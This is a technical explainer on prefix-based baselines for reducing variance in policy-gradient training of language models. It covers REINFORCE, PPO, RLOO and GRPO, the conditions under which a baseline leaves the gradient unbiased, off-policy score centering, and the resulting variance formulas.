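# Prefix-based baselines for variance reduction in policy-gradient training of language models

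## How policy gradients train a language model, and why they are noisy

A prefix-based baseline is a number that a training algorithm computes from the text a language model has written so far and subtracts from the model's reward before updating the model. Under certain conditions, this subtraction leaves the average update unchanged and can make individual updates much less noisy. The technique belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries out behaviour, receives a numerical reward and shifts towards behaviour that received higher rewards. Developers use reinforcement learning to train language models to follow instructions and to improve them at mathematics and programming, where software can check the answer.

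A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, such as a question, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, draws one at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. It stops when it draws a special end token or reaches a length limit. The prefix at a given position is the prompt plus the tokens generated before that position. The policy is the model viewed as a rule that turns each prefix into a probability distribution over the next token. A rollout is one complete response sampled from the policy.

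Write $x$ for the prompt, $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ for a response of $T$ tokens, and $s_t = (x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$ for the prefix before token $t$. The policy $\pi_\theta$ depends on parameters $\theta$, the adjustable numbers inside the network, of which there are usually billions. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t).$$

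*Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) maps the standard terms of reinforcement learning onto text generation by treating the prefix as the state and the next token as the action. Each transition is deterministic given the action, because the new prefix is the old one with that token added. Once the prompt is fixed, all the randomness in a rollout comes from the model sampling its tokens.

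The reward $R(x, y)$ is usually a single number for the finished response, and tokens before the last one typically receive no reward. The number may come from a second network trained on human judgements of which of two answers is better, or from a program that compares the final answer with a known solution or runs tests on generated code.

### REINFORCE

Training should find parameters that make the expected reward $J(\theta)$ large. The natural method is to follow the gradient of $J$, the direction in parameter space in which it rises fastest. Nobody can compute that gradient exactly, since it involves a sum over every response the model might give. The usual way round this goes back to Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, who gave the resulting family of algorithms the name REINFORCE. For one prompt, the derivation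 takes a single line:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

The second step uses the identity $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$. This makes the right-hand side an average over responses, weighted by how often the policy produces them, so we can estimate it from a handful of rollouts. Because the calculation never differentiates the reward, any procedure that returns a number can supply the reward.

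Because the logarithm of a product is a sum, the estimate from one rollout is

$$\hat g = R(x,y) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t).$$

Each term in the sum is a token's score, meaning the gradient of its log-probability with respect to the parameters, not a rating of its quality. Moving the parameters in the direction of the score makes the token more likely after that prefix, and moving them the opposite way makes it less likely. The reward sets the direction and size of the step.

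This version treats the whole response as one action. The token-by-token version gives each score its own multiplier, the return-to-go $G_t$, which is the sum of the rewards that come at or after token $t$:

$$\hat g = \sum_{t=1}^{T} G_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t).$$

A token cannot influence a reward that arrived before it, and *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows that dropping those earlier rewards does not change the expected gradient. When the only reward comes at the end, $G_t = R$ at every position, so the two estimators are the same. Jang (2026) makes this point in *AlphaGo Podcast Errata* to correct his earlier claim that training token by token is noisier than training on whole responses. When rewards also arrive before the end, he now expects the token-by-token form to be less noisy, because it leaves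 out rewards that came before the token.

### Where the noise comes from

The estimate is right on average, but a single rollout can give a value far from that average. One reason is that one final reward multiplies every score. For example, a 4,000-token solution to a mathematics problem might include a false start but still end with the right answer. The reward of 1 then raises the probability of every token, including those in the false start. The difference between useful and useless tokens emerges only over many rollouts, some with the false start and some without. Shen and colleagues describe this kind of credit as "causally coarse".

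Variation in the size of the reward also adds noise. In *ReMax*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained a 7-billion-parameter model against a learned reward and found values from -14.25 to 7.25 within one small batch of prompts and responses. After a full pass through the training data, the range was still -8.125 to 7.56. Much of this spread comes from the prompts, since a request for a short story and a question about a capital city have quite different reward distributions. A large multiplier may therefore mean only that almost any response to that prompt does well.

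The other reason is the length of the response, because the scores are summed over its tokens. Jang writes the variance of the estimate as $T$ variance terms, one for each token, plus a covariance for each of the $T(T-1)/2$ pairs of tokens. A 4,000-token response has nearly eight million pairs. In the worst case, where most of the covariances are positive, the variance grows with the square of the length. The scores themselves are uncorrelated across positions, since each averages to zero given its prefix, but multiplying them all by the same reward can make their products correlated. Even with no covariance, the variance grows in proportion to length, which is still a problem for responses of thousands of tokens.

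An extreme case shows how much of this noise is unnecessary. Suppose every response to a prompt earns a reward of 1. No change to the policy can raise the expected reward, so the true gradient is zero. The REINFORCE estimate, however, is the sum of the scores. For a single parameter, if each token's score is +0.5 or -0.5 with equal chance, a 4,000-token response gives an estimate with a standard deviation of about 32. If every response earned 0 instead, the learning problem would be the same, but the estimate would always be zero.

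### Subtracting a baseline

The remedy is to shift the reward before multiplying. A baseline $b_t$ is a number subtracted from the return, so that the estimate becomes

$$\hat g = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (G_t - b_t)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t).$$

The difference $G_t - b_t$ is the advantage, the multiplier for token $t$. It estimates the true advantage, which is the expected return after choosing this token minus the expected return from the prefix before the choice.

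The smallest example has a response of one token and a vocabulary of two. Token A has a reward of 11, token B has a reward of 10, and each has probability 0.5. The policy's single parameter is a logit, which the logistic function turns into the probability $p$ of token A. Williams derived the score for this kind of unit, which is $1 - p$ for token A and $-p$ for token B, here +0.5 and -0.5. The expected reward is $10 + p$, so the true gradient with respect to the logit is $p(1-p) = 0.25$.

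| Sampled token | Reward | Score | Gradient sample, no baseline | Gradient sample, baseline 10.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | +0.5 | 5.5 | 0.25 |
| B | 10 | -0.5 | -5.0 | 0.25 |
| Average | 10.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Without a baseline, both samples miss the true gradient by 5.25, which is 21 times the gradient itself. Half of the time, the model draws B, and because B's reward is positive, the update has the wrong sign and makes the better token less likely. It would take 441 samples to reduce the standard error of the average to the size of the true gradient. With a baseline of 10.5, the advantages are +0.5 and -0.5, so both samples equal 0.25 and the variance is zero.

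Any other constant baseline would also have left the average at 0.25, because the score averages to zero (the next section gives the proof and its conditions). A baseline of 10, for instance, gives samples of 0.5 and 0. The noise can cancel completely in this example because there are only two tokens and one parameter. With a real vocabulary and a long response, some noise nearly always remains, whatever the baseline.

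REINFORCE already included a baseline in 1992. Williams suggested a running average of past rewards but acknowledged that his analysis gave no basis for preferring one baseline to another. The running average still takes the least compute, but it is the same for all prompts, so it cannot correct for the difference between the story that usually earns 7 and the factual question that usually earns -3. Later methods try to improve on it, but each has a drawback.

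### The baselines in common use

A critic is a compute-intensive choice of baseline. It is a second network trained to predict the prefix value, which is the expected return if the current policy continues from a given prefix. Critics came to language models with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) developed the method on simulated robots and Atari games. PPO reuses each batch of rollouts for several updates, so it weights each advantage by the ratio of the action's new probability to its old one. It clips that ratio so that moving a probability too far from its old value doesn't improve the objective further. The critic's prediction serves as the baseline, and it can change from token to token because the critic reads the text up to each position.

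PPO was the usual algorithm in the first years of training on human feedback. Its critic is typically about as large as the language model and also needs training. Li and colleagues attributed 46% of GPU memory to the critic and its training machinery when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) note that PPO keeps up to four models in memory at once: the policy, a frozen reference copy of it, the critic and the reward model. Han and Hu add that the values of prefixes are often hard to estimate, a problem discussed in the section on other ways to estimate what a prefix is worth.

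Ahmadian and colleagues also doubted that noise was much of a problem for language models. A pretrained model concentrates its probability on a few plausible tokens at each step, so they expected fewer large, erratic updates than with a policy that starts from random parameters. To test this, they varied a PPO setting that reduces variance but adds bias by replacing part of the observed return with the critic's predictions. Training went best with no replacement and got steadily worse as they replaced more. This is good evidence against accepting bias to reduce variance, at least for the dialogue and summarisation tasks in their experiments. It isn't evidence against unbiased baselines, because the best setting still subtracted a learned baseline, and the method the paper recommends is built around a baseline.

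ReMax (2023) removes the critic. For each prompt, Li and colleagues generate one additional response greedily, taking the most probable token at every step, and use its reward as the baseline. This requires one more generation and one more reward evaluation per prompt, but training still ran about 1.6 times as fast as PPO in their tests. However, the baseline depends on a single response, which may not be typical of what the policy produces. If the reward is pass or fail, the baseline can only be 0 or 1, even for a prompt that the model solves half the time.

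REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) samples several rollouts for the same prompt and lets them serve as baselines for one another. The idea comes from Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2019), in *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!*, and Ahmadian and colleagues brought it to the training of language models on human preferences. With $G$ rollouts, the leave-one-out baseline for rollout $i$ is the average reward of the others:

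$$b_i = \frac{1}{G-1} \sum_{j \neq i} R(x, y_j).$$

It adapts to the prompt and to the current state of the policy, and in experiments by Ahmadian and colleagues it was much more effective than a moving average. It takes more sampling time, however, because every prompt needs several responses.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), introduced in 2024, keeps PPO's clipping but replaces the critic with the group-mean baseline, which is the average reward of all $G$ rollouts, including the one being scored. Suppose four rollouts earn 1, 1, 0 and 0. The group mean is 0.5, so a correct response has an advantage of 0.5. The leave-one-out baseline for that response is 1/3, which gives an advantage of 2/3. The first advantage is 3/4 of the second, and Han and Hu show that in general the group-mean gradient estimate is $(G-1)/G$ times the leave-one-out estimate, a factor that the learning rate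 absorbs. The original GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this division gives extra weight to prompts that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. A later variant, Dr. GRPO, leaves it out. In both versions, a prompt whose rollouts all earn the same reward contributes nothing through the advantage.

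*Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (2025) compares ReMax, RLOO and GRPO, which all use a single baseline value per response and apply it to every token. Ahmadian and colleagues defend this practice by arguing that if only finished responses earn rewards, one can treat the whole response as a single action and ignore the partial texts. This simplification is reasonable and keeps the estimate correct on average, but it prevents the baseline from using what the text so far reveals about how the response will turn out.

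If the policy solves a problem half of the time, the group mean is about 0.5. In one rollout, the first 3,000 tokens might contain a correct derivation from which the policy would reach the right answer 95% of the time. The group-mean baseline still gives each remaining token an advantage of +0.5 or -0.5, as though the chance of success were 50%. A baseline of 0.95 from that point on would give those tokens +0.05 in 95% of continuations and -0.95 in the other 5%, reducing the average squared advantage from 0.25 to under 0.05. A good critic could supply the 0.95, but this would require training and storing a second large network. Prefix-based baselines without a critic have to estimate this probability another way.

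## Which baselines leave the gradient unbiased

A baseline is admissible if subtracting it leaves the expected gradient unchanged. The test for this rests on a property of the score: at a fixed prefix, the score of the next token averages to zero. Write $\psi_t = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)$ for the score of token $t$. Averaging over every token $v$ in the vocabulary gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\psi_t \mid s_t] = \sum_v \pi_\theta(v \mid s_t)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(v \mid s_t) = \sum_v \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(v \mid s_t) = \nabla_\theta \sum_v \pi_\theta(v \mid s_t) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

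The second step uses the identity $\pi \nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi$ from the derivation of REINFORCE. The rest follows because the probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to one for any parameters, so their gradients sum to zero. In the two-token example, the contributions $p(1-p)$ and $-(1-p)p$ cancel.

Subtracting a baseline $b_t$ that depends only on the prefix $s_t$ leaves the gradient unbiased. Once the prefix is fixed, so is $b_t$, and it comes out of the average: $\mathbb{E}[b_t \psi_t \mid s_t] = b_t\, \mathbb{E}[\psi_t \mid s_t] = 0$. This holds separately at every position, so the baseline can change from token to token, as it does in *The Optimal Token Baseline* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026). The proof doesn't require $b_t$ to predict the return well. Even a baseline of one million leaves the gradient unbiased, though it would make the updates too noisy to be useful. The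 training code must treat $b_t$ as a constant when it differentiates, even if the model being trained produced it.

### The condition, and what passes it

A baseline may also use information from outside the prefix. Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026), in *LE CRITIQUE*, call this auxiliary information $z_t$ and require it to be independent of the current token given the prefix, written $z_t \perp y_t \mid s_t$. The average of the product then splits into a product of averages:

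$$\mathbb{E}[b(s_t, z_t)\, \psi_t \mid s_t] = \mathbb{E}[b(s_t, z_t) \mid s_t]\; \mathbb{E}[\psi_t \mid s_t] = 0.$$

Given the prefix, the auxiliary information $z_t$ must reveal nothing about which token the policy will draw next. It can still reveal a great deal about the final reward, and must do so for the baseline to be useful. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) likewise say in *Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization* that the subtracted term should correlate with the return but not vary with the current token.

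*Credit Assignment Techniques in Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Weber, Heess and colleagues, 2019) gives an easy way to check whether a baseline leaves the gradient unbiased. It represents the computation as a graph, where each quantity is a node with arrows to the nodes that depend on it directly. Any function of nodes that do not descend from the sampled variable is a valid baseline for that variable. A token's descendants are all later tokens in the same rollout and anything computed from text that contains the token.

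| Quantity subtracted at token $t$ | Admissible? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A constant, or a running average of rewards from earlier batches | Yes | Fixed before the policy draws the token |
| Any function of the prefix, such as a critic's prediction | Yes | Fixed once the prefix is |
| A checkpoint reward from before the token | Yes | Depends on earlier text and a separately sampled answer |
| A reference answer to the problem | Yes | The policy does not see it |
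| Other rollouts for the same prompt, with their rewards | Yes | Sampled independently of this one |
| A checkpoint reward from after the token | No | The scored text contains the token |
| The rollout's own final reward | No | The token can affect it |
| Later tokens, the final length, or feedback on this rollout | No | All of them can depend on the token |

The checkpoint reward appears on both sides of this table because it is admissible for some tokens and not others. If the checkpoint comes after 2,000 tokens, its reward is admissible for token 2,001 onward but not for the first 2,000. Sampling an answer at the checkpoint adds some randomness but does not bias the gradient for later tokens, because the rollout continues from the reasoning and not from that answer. The reference answer is useful mainly to a critic, which can compare the partial solution with it. The section on other ways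 to estimate what a prefix is worth describes such critics.

If a critic's parameters depend on the rollout's outcome, its prediction is no longer a function of the prefix alone. Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018) point out in *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning* that fitting a baseline to the current batch and then using it on that batch biases the gradient. A flexible enough network could memorise the returns and shrink every advantage to zero. Computing the policy update before fitting the critic avoids this bias.

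### What an inadmissible baseline does

The simplest example of a baseline that biases the gradient is a fraction $c$ of the rollout's own reward. Subtracting it changes the multiplier from $R$ to $R - cR = (1-c)R$, so the expected gradient shrinks to $(1-c)\nabla_\theta J$. In the two-token example, with rewards of 11 and 10, subtracting half leaves 5.5 and 5. The gradient samples are then 2.75 and -2.5, which average 0.125 instead of the true 0.25. Subtracting the whole reward makes both samples zero, and so the variance is zero too. Low variance is therefore not evidence that a baseline leaves the gradient unbiased.

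Halving the gradient is a mild fault, since doubling the learning rate undoes it. A checkpoint reward measured after the token does something worse, because it changes the direction of the update. Call that reward $C$. For tokens after the checkpoint, $C$ is admissible and drops out. For tokens before it, the average of $C\psi_t$, summed over positions, is the gradient of the expected checkpoint reward (holding the way the model answers at the checkpoint fixed). Subtracting $C$ everywhere therefore gives an expected update of

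$$\nabla_\theta \big(\mathbb{E}[R] - \mathbb{E}[C]\big),$$

which trains the policy to do well at the end and badly at the checkpoint. Suppose one opening leads to the right answer by the checkpoint and keeps it, while another gets there only afterwards. Both finish with a reward of 1, but their multipliers are $1-1=0$ and $1-0=1$, so training favours the slower opening.

### Why the group mean only rescales the gradient

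The group-mean baseline breaks the rule, since it contains the reward of the rollout being scored. It gets away with this because that reward has the same share in every rollout's baseline. With $G$ rollouts and group mean $\bar R$, separate out the rollout's own reward:

$$R_i - \bar R = R_i - \frac{1}{G}R_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j = \frac{G-1}{G}\Big(R_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j\Big).$$

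The bracket on the right is the leave-one-out advantage. Its baseline is admissible, so the expected gradient is exactly $(G-1)/G$ times the true one. For eight rollouts, this factor is 7/8, which is a harmless constant as long as every prompt has the same number of rollouts.

The error from including a rollout in its own baseline is a pure rescaling when every rollout in the group has equal weight. In practice, Li and colleagues (2026) estimate the baseline with a weighted group average, in which a rollout's weight grows with the size of its scores so far, including the current token's score. The rollout's share of its own baseline then varies with the token, so the error is no longer a pure rescaling. They state that this bias is of order $1/N$ for a group of $N$ and treat it as negligible, which is probably fair for large groups but less obviously so for the groups of four they recommend.

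*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does not contradict the rescaling result, because its finding concerns only groups with at least one right and one wrong answer. For a prompt that the policy solves 10% of the time, about 57% of groups of eight are mixed in this way, and their average group mean is 0.176. Over all groups, the average is 0.1, which matches the true success rate. A correct answer in a mixed group gets an average advantage of 0.79 instead of 0.9, which is the factor 7/8 again. The other groups contribute nothing to the gradient, so averaging over mixed groups alone multiplies this prompt's expected gradient by about 1/0.57 without changing its direction. It does change the relative weight of hard and easy prompts.

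### Baselines that depend on the action

The independence condition is sufficient but not necessary, and researchers in classical reinforcement learning have tried to go beyond it. A baseline $\phi(s_t, y_t)$ that depends on the chosen action is usable if the algorithm adds back, on average, what the subtraction removed:

$$\hat g_t = \big(G_t - \phi(s_t, y_t)\big)\,\psi_t + \nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{v \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t)}\big[\phi(s_t, v)\big].$$

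$\phi$ can predict the return more accurately because it makes its prediction after the action is chosen. Several papers in 2017 and 2018 reported that this greatly reduced variance and sped up learning on simulated robots.

Tucker and colleagues tested the explanation by splitting the variance into parts due to which states the agent visits, which action it takes there and what happens afterwards. An action-dependent baseline can reduce only the part due to the action, and an ordinary state-dependent baseline already removes much of that. On a simulated humanoid with plain returns, most of the variance came from what happened after the action, so even a perfect action-dependent baseline would hardly have helped. With a return estimate that suppresses this later noise, a perfect one would have helped, but learned action-dependent baselines gave about the same variance as learned state-dependent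 ones.

The reported gains had other causes. The code for one method, Q-Prop, rescaled the advantage term but not the correction term, which introduced bias. With both terms rescaled, Q-Prop did no better than the standard algorithm it was meant to improve on. Another paper reported variance reductions of up to six orders of magnitude, which Tucker and colleagues traced to a badly fitted value function. They found that adding a plain state-dependent baseline reduced the variance by about as much.

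The critique covers continuous control, and Tucker and colleagues expect action-dependent baselines to be more useful where a single action can decide the outcome, such as a step off a cliff. Some tokens may also decide the outcome. But for a language model, an exact correction needs a value of $\phi$ for every token in the vocabulary (about 152,000 for the Qwen3 models) at every position. A better function of the prefix is therefore a more attractive option.

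Even the rollout's own return can serve as a baseline if it is weighted correctly. *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (2019) multiplies the return by the ratio of the action's probability under the policy to its probability given the return that followed. By Bayes' rule, the weighted return's average equals the state's value after every action, so the baseline adds no bias. However, a network has to learn the second probability. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which also builds baselines from future events to separate an action's effect from luck, warns that inaccurate hindsight predictions bias the gradient.

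### A case with a reward at every position

A tokenizer divides text into tokens and is normally fixed before training. In *You Can Learn Tokenization End-to-End with Reinforcement Learning*, Dauncey and Wattenhofer (2026) instead train a policy that reads text byte by byte and decides after each byte whether to end a token there. The rewards for a decision are the log-probabilities the model assigns to the bytes that follow, so every position has a reward. Plain REINFORCE was too noisy to learn efficiently in this setting.

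Much of the noise comes from the text itself, because some bytes are hard to predict however one divides the text. Dauncey and Wattenhofer estimate this difficulty with an early readout, a prediction of the same byte from the network's first layers, before the token boundaries have any effect. They subtract its log-probability from the reward:

$$r_i = \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i}, a_{<i}) - \log p_\theta^{\text{early}}(x_i \mid x_{<i}),$$

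where $x_i$ is a byte and $a_i$ a boundary decision. The justification is the zero-mean score: any term independent of the decision may go in.

The subtracted terms here concern bytes that come after the decision, but they are still admissible because the training text already contains those bytes and no boundary decision changes them. In text generation, the policy writes the later tokens itself, so a term computed from them depends on the current token. A term is admissible if the policy's choice cannot influence it, and position in the sequence is only a guide to that.

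The method's other steps do not keep the gradient strictly unbiased. Discounting rewards by 1% per byte adds a little bias but greatly reduces variance, as the paper acknowledges. The method also subtracts a batch average at each position. This average includes the sequence's own return, so the rescaling argument above applies.

### When the rollouts come from a slightly different policy

The proof assumed that the tokens were sampled from the policy being trained. In practice, one program generates the rollouts and another computes the gradients. The two can assign different probabilities to the same token because of rounding, lower numerical precision in the sampler, or sampler weights that are a few updates old. If the sampler draws tokens from $q$ instead of $\pi_\theta$, the average score at a prefix is $\sum_v q(v \mid s_t) \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(v \mid s_t)$, which is generally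 not zero.

Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, split the expected update at a prefix into a signal and a drift:

$$\mathbb{E}_q[R\,\psi_t \mid s_t] = \underbrace{\mathrm{Cov}_q(R, \psi_t \mid s_t)}_{\text{signal}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q[R \mid s_t]\;\mathbb{E}_q[\psi_t \mid s_t]}_{\text{drift}}.$$

The drift contains no information about which token led to which reward. When the expected reward is positive, it pulls the trained policy towards the sampler. The sampler then receives the new weights and moves too, so the error can build up over many updates.

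The standard correction multiplies each score by an importance ratio, $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)/q(y_t \mid s_t)$. With the full ratio, $q$ cancels in the expectation, so the original proof applies and the weighted score again averages to zero. But the ratio can be very large for a token to which the sampler assigned a very low probability, so most implementations clip or truncate it, which moves the average away from zero.

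In the two-token example, suppose the trained policy gives each token probability 0.5, while the sampler draws A with probability 0.6. The full ratios are 0.83 for A and 1.25 for B, and truncation caps them at 1.1.

| Estimator | Baseline 0 | Baseline 5 | Baseline 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampler matches the policy | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Mismatch, no ratios | 1.30 | 0.80 | -0.70 |
| Mismatch, full ratios | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
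| Mismatch, ratios capped at 1.1 | 0.55 | 0.40 | -0.05 |
| Ratios capped at 1.1, score centred | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

The entries are expected gradients. With capped ratios, the weighted score averages 0.03, so each unit of baseline shifts the expected gradient by 0.03. A large enough constant baseline reverses the gradient's sign, though a baseline can also reduce the bias, as 5 does here.

Han and Hu instead estimate the covariance between the reward and the weighted score. Adding a constant to the reward does not change this covariance, which equals the ordinary policy gradient when the ratios are complete or the two policies agree. Computing a covariance requires centring only one of the two quantities, so one can subtract either the mean reward or the mean weighted score.

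If the method uses a single ratio for the whole response, the group mean is enough. The deviations $R_i - \bar R$ add up to zero, so a constant offset in all the weighted scores cancels. With a separate ratio for each token, the offset does not cancel, because the average weighted score $\bar\psi(s_t)$ varies by prefix and each rollout passes through different prefixes. Han and Hu show that the group-mean estimate then contains an extra term, the covariance between the reward and the sum of these averages along the rollout.

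Score centering, introduced by Marek and Ryabinin, removes that term by subtracting $\bar\psi(s_t)$ from the weighted score at each position. This average can be computed because it is a sum over the vocabulary. Storing the sampler's full probabilities for 1,024 rollouts of 32,000 tokens would take about 20 terabytes, but the probabilities of the 128 most likely tokens at each position were enough, and the extra running time was within 1%. In a test on a 30-billion-parameter model with a very coarsely rounded sampler, centering reached 30% training accuracy, truncated ratios reached 12%, and every other method stayed under 5%. With mild rounding, even uncorrected training was stable, so the evidence for centering comes mostly from severe mismatch, which Marek and Ryabinin used as a stand-in for much longer runs.

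Centering does not make the sampler's data equivalent to the policy's own. Bai, Ye and colleagues (2026) explain in *Regularized Score Centering* that the prefixes still come from the sampler, and so do the continuations that determine how good a token looks. They found that centering can fail when the policy moves far from the sampler, and added a penalty that keeps the two close.

Han and Hu prove their results for baselines that are constant for a given prompt. What they imply for a checkpoint reward, which varies with the prefix, is an inference from the formulas above. Let $w_t$ be the truncated ratio and $V_q(s_t)$ the prefix value when the sampler continues the text. For an admissible baseline $b(s_t)$,

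$$\mathbb{E}_q\big[(R - b(s_t))\,w_t\psi_t \mid s_t\big] = \mathrm{Cov}_q(R, w_t\psi_t \mid s_t) + \big(V_q(s_t) - b(s_t)\big)\,\bar\psi(s_t).$$

With exact score centering, the last term vanishes whatever $b$ is, so a prefix-varying baseline adds no more bias than a constant one. Without centering, the bias depends on how far the baseline is from the prefix value. Marek and Ryabinin note that an exact value function cancels the drift. If the sampler succeeds 95% of the time from a given prefix, a group mean of 0.5 multiplies the drift by 0.45 and a checkpoint reward of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.05. A checkpoint reward of 0, from a model that could not yet produce its answer, multiplies it by 0.95. A good checkpoint reward would therefore reduce bias as well as noise, but a misleading one would increase bias.

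The direction in which PPO's clipping limits the ratio depends on the sign of the advantage, and hence on the baseline. Centering the score with a weight that depends only on the ratio does not account for this, so changing the baseline can still change the expected update.

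## How much noise a baseline removes, and when that helps training

The main reason to prefer one admissible baseline to another is that it removes more noise. At a single token, the noise is the spread of $(G_t - b_t)\psi_t$ around its average. If the size of the score is unrelated to the size of the advantage, this spread is roughly proportional to the mean squared advantage, $\mathbb{E}[(G_t - b_t)^2]$, and the best baseline is the best predictor of the return. Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Variance*, point out that most work on baselines relies on this assumption, often implicitly.

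### The correlation formula

Statisticians use the term control variate for a quantity that one subtracts from a noisy measurement to cancel part of its noise, knowing what the subtraction does to the average. Greensmith, Bartlett and Baxter (2004), in *Variance Reduction Techniques for Gradient Estimates in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse baselines in this way. Let $B$ be any admissible quantity that varies with the prefix, such as a checkpoint reward, and subtract $c$ times $B$ from the final reward $R$:

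$$\mathrm{Var}(R - cB) = \mathrm{Var}(R) - 2c\,\mathrm{Cov}(R,B) + c^2\,\mathrm{Var}(B).$$

This is a parabola in $c$, with its lowest point at $c^* = \mathrm{Cov}(R,B)/\mathrm{Var}(B)$. Putting $c^*$ back into the formula gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(R - c^*B) = (1-\rho^2)\,\mathrm{Var}(R),$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between $R$ and $B$. The share that disappears, $\rho^2$, is the explained variance of the scaled baseline. A correlation of 0.5 removes only a quarter of the variance, while 0.8 removes 64% and 0.9 removes 81%. Averaging over more independent rollouts divides the variance by their number, so a correlation of 0.8 is worth about as much as 2.8 times as many rollouts, at least for the tokens where the baseline applies.

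The multiplier matters when $B$ is noisy. Suppose the model gives one pass-or-fail answer at a checkpoint, and this answer is right as often as the final one. Then $B$ and $R$ have the same variance, $c^*$ equals $\rho$, and subtracting $B$ unscaled leaves $2(1-\rho)$ times the original variance. With a correlation of 0.4, that is 120%, so the baseline adds noise. Subtracting $0.4B$ instead leaves 84%. Averaging several answers at the checkpoint makes $B$ less noisy and brings the best multiplier closer to 1. An exact prefix value needs no scaling because its covariance with the return equals its own variance. The section on Budget Relative Policy Optimization gives correlations measured in practice.

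In training, the multiplier has to be fitted to other data, since fitting it to the same rollouts would make the baseline depend on their rewards. Venkatraman and colleagues mix a critic's prediction with the leave-one-out mean and find the best weight by least squares, the same calculation as above. To avoid this dependence, they use a weight fitted only to earlier batches for each new batch.

Explained variance ignores constant errors. A critic whose predictions are all exactly 10 above the actual returns has an explained variance of 1, yet it gives every token an advantage of -10. A baseline therefore also has to get the average right, which a prompt-level mean does well.

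### How the noise is spread along a response

Write $V_t = \mathbb{E}[R \mid s_t]$ for the prefix value before token $t$, when the only reward comes at the end. $V_1$ is the average reward for the prompt. After the last token nothing remains uncertain, so $V_{T+1} = R$. In between, the value moves up and down as the model writes, but it has no predictable drift:

$$\mathbb{E}[V_{t+1} \mid s_t] = V_t.$$

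The values $V_t$ form a martingale, meaning that the expected value after the next token equals the current value. If the value were expected to rise, the current value would be too low. The change $\Delta_t = V_{t+1} - V_t$ is the true advantage of token $t$, because the next prefix is the current one with that token added.

The gap between the final reward and the current value is the sum of all the changes still to come, $R - V_t = \sum_{k \ge t} \Delta_k$. Each change averages to zero given everything before it, so changes at different positions are uncorrelated. Squaring the sum and averaging leaves only the squared terms:

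$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R - V_t)^2\big] = \sum_{k \ge t} \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta_k^2\big].$$

At $t = 1$, the right-hand side is the whole variance of the reward for that prompt. Even a perfect group mean leaves this whole sum at every token, while an exact prefix value leaves only the terms from token $t$ onward. With the prefix value, the remaining noise therefore decreases over the response, fastest at the steps that decide the outcome.

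If a policy solves a problem half the time and the reward is 1 or 0, the variance of the reward is $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. If one reasoning step then moves the value to 0.9 or 0.1 with equal chance, that step accounts for $0.4^2 = 0.16$ of the variance, and the remaining $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$ comes from later text. After the step, a baseline equal to the prefix value leaves a variance of 0.09, while the group mean still leaves 0.25. The correlation formula gives the same result, since the new value has a correlation of 0.8 with the final reward and $(1 - 0.8^2) \times 0.25 = 0.09$.

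The benefit is larger when the step comes earlier. If the step ends at token 1,000 of a 4,000-token response, the mean squared advantage over the whole response falls from 0.25 to 0.13. If it ends at token 3,500, the mean falls only to 0.23. This decline is an average over rollouts, and the outcome of a single rollout can become less certain, for example when a model that was 90% likely to succeed makes a mistake that lowers its chance to 50%.

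No baseline removes the noise that arises after the token it applies to. At the deciding step, the exact prefix value is still 0.5, so the mean squared advantage is 0.25. Of this, 0.16 comes from the choice and 0.09 from randomness after it. Removing the 0.09 would require replacing the observed return with a prediction, which introduces bias if the prediction is wrong.

### Why a better prompt-level mean cannot close the gap

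With $G$ rollouts and a success probability $p$, the leave-one-out mean has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/(G-1)}$. Venkatraman and colleagues use this formula to estimate how much larger groups would help. Even at $p = 0.5$, where the error is greatest, going from 8 rollouts to 16 reduces it only from 0.19 to 0.13. With a fixed batch size, doubling the group size also halves the number of different problems in the batch.

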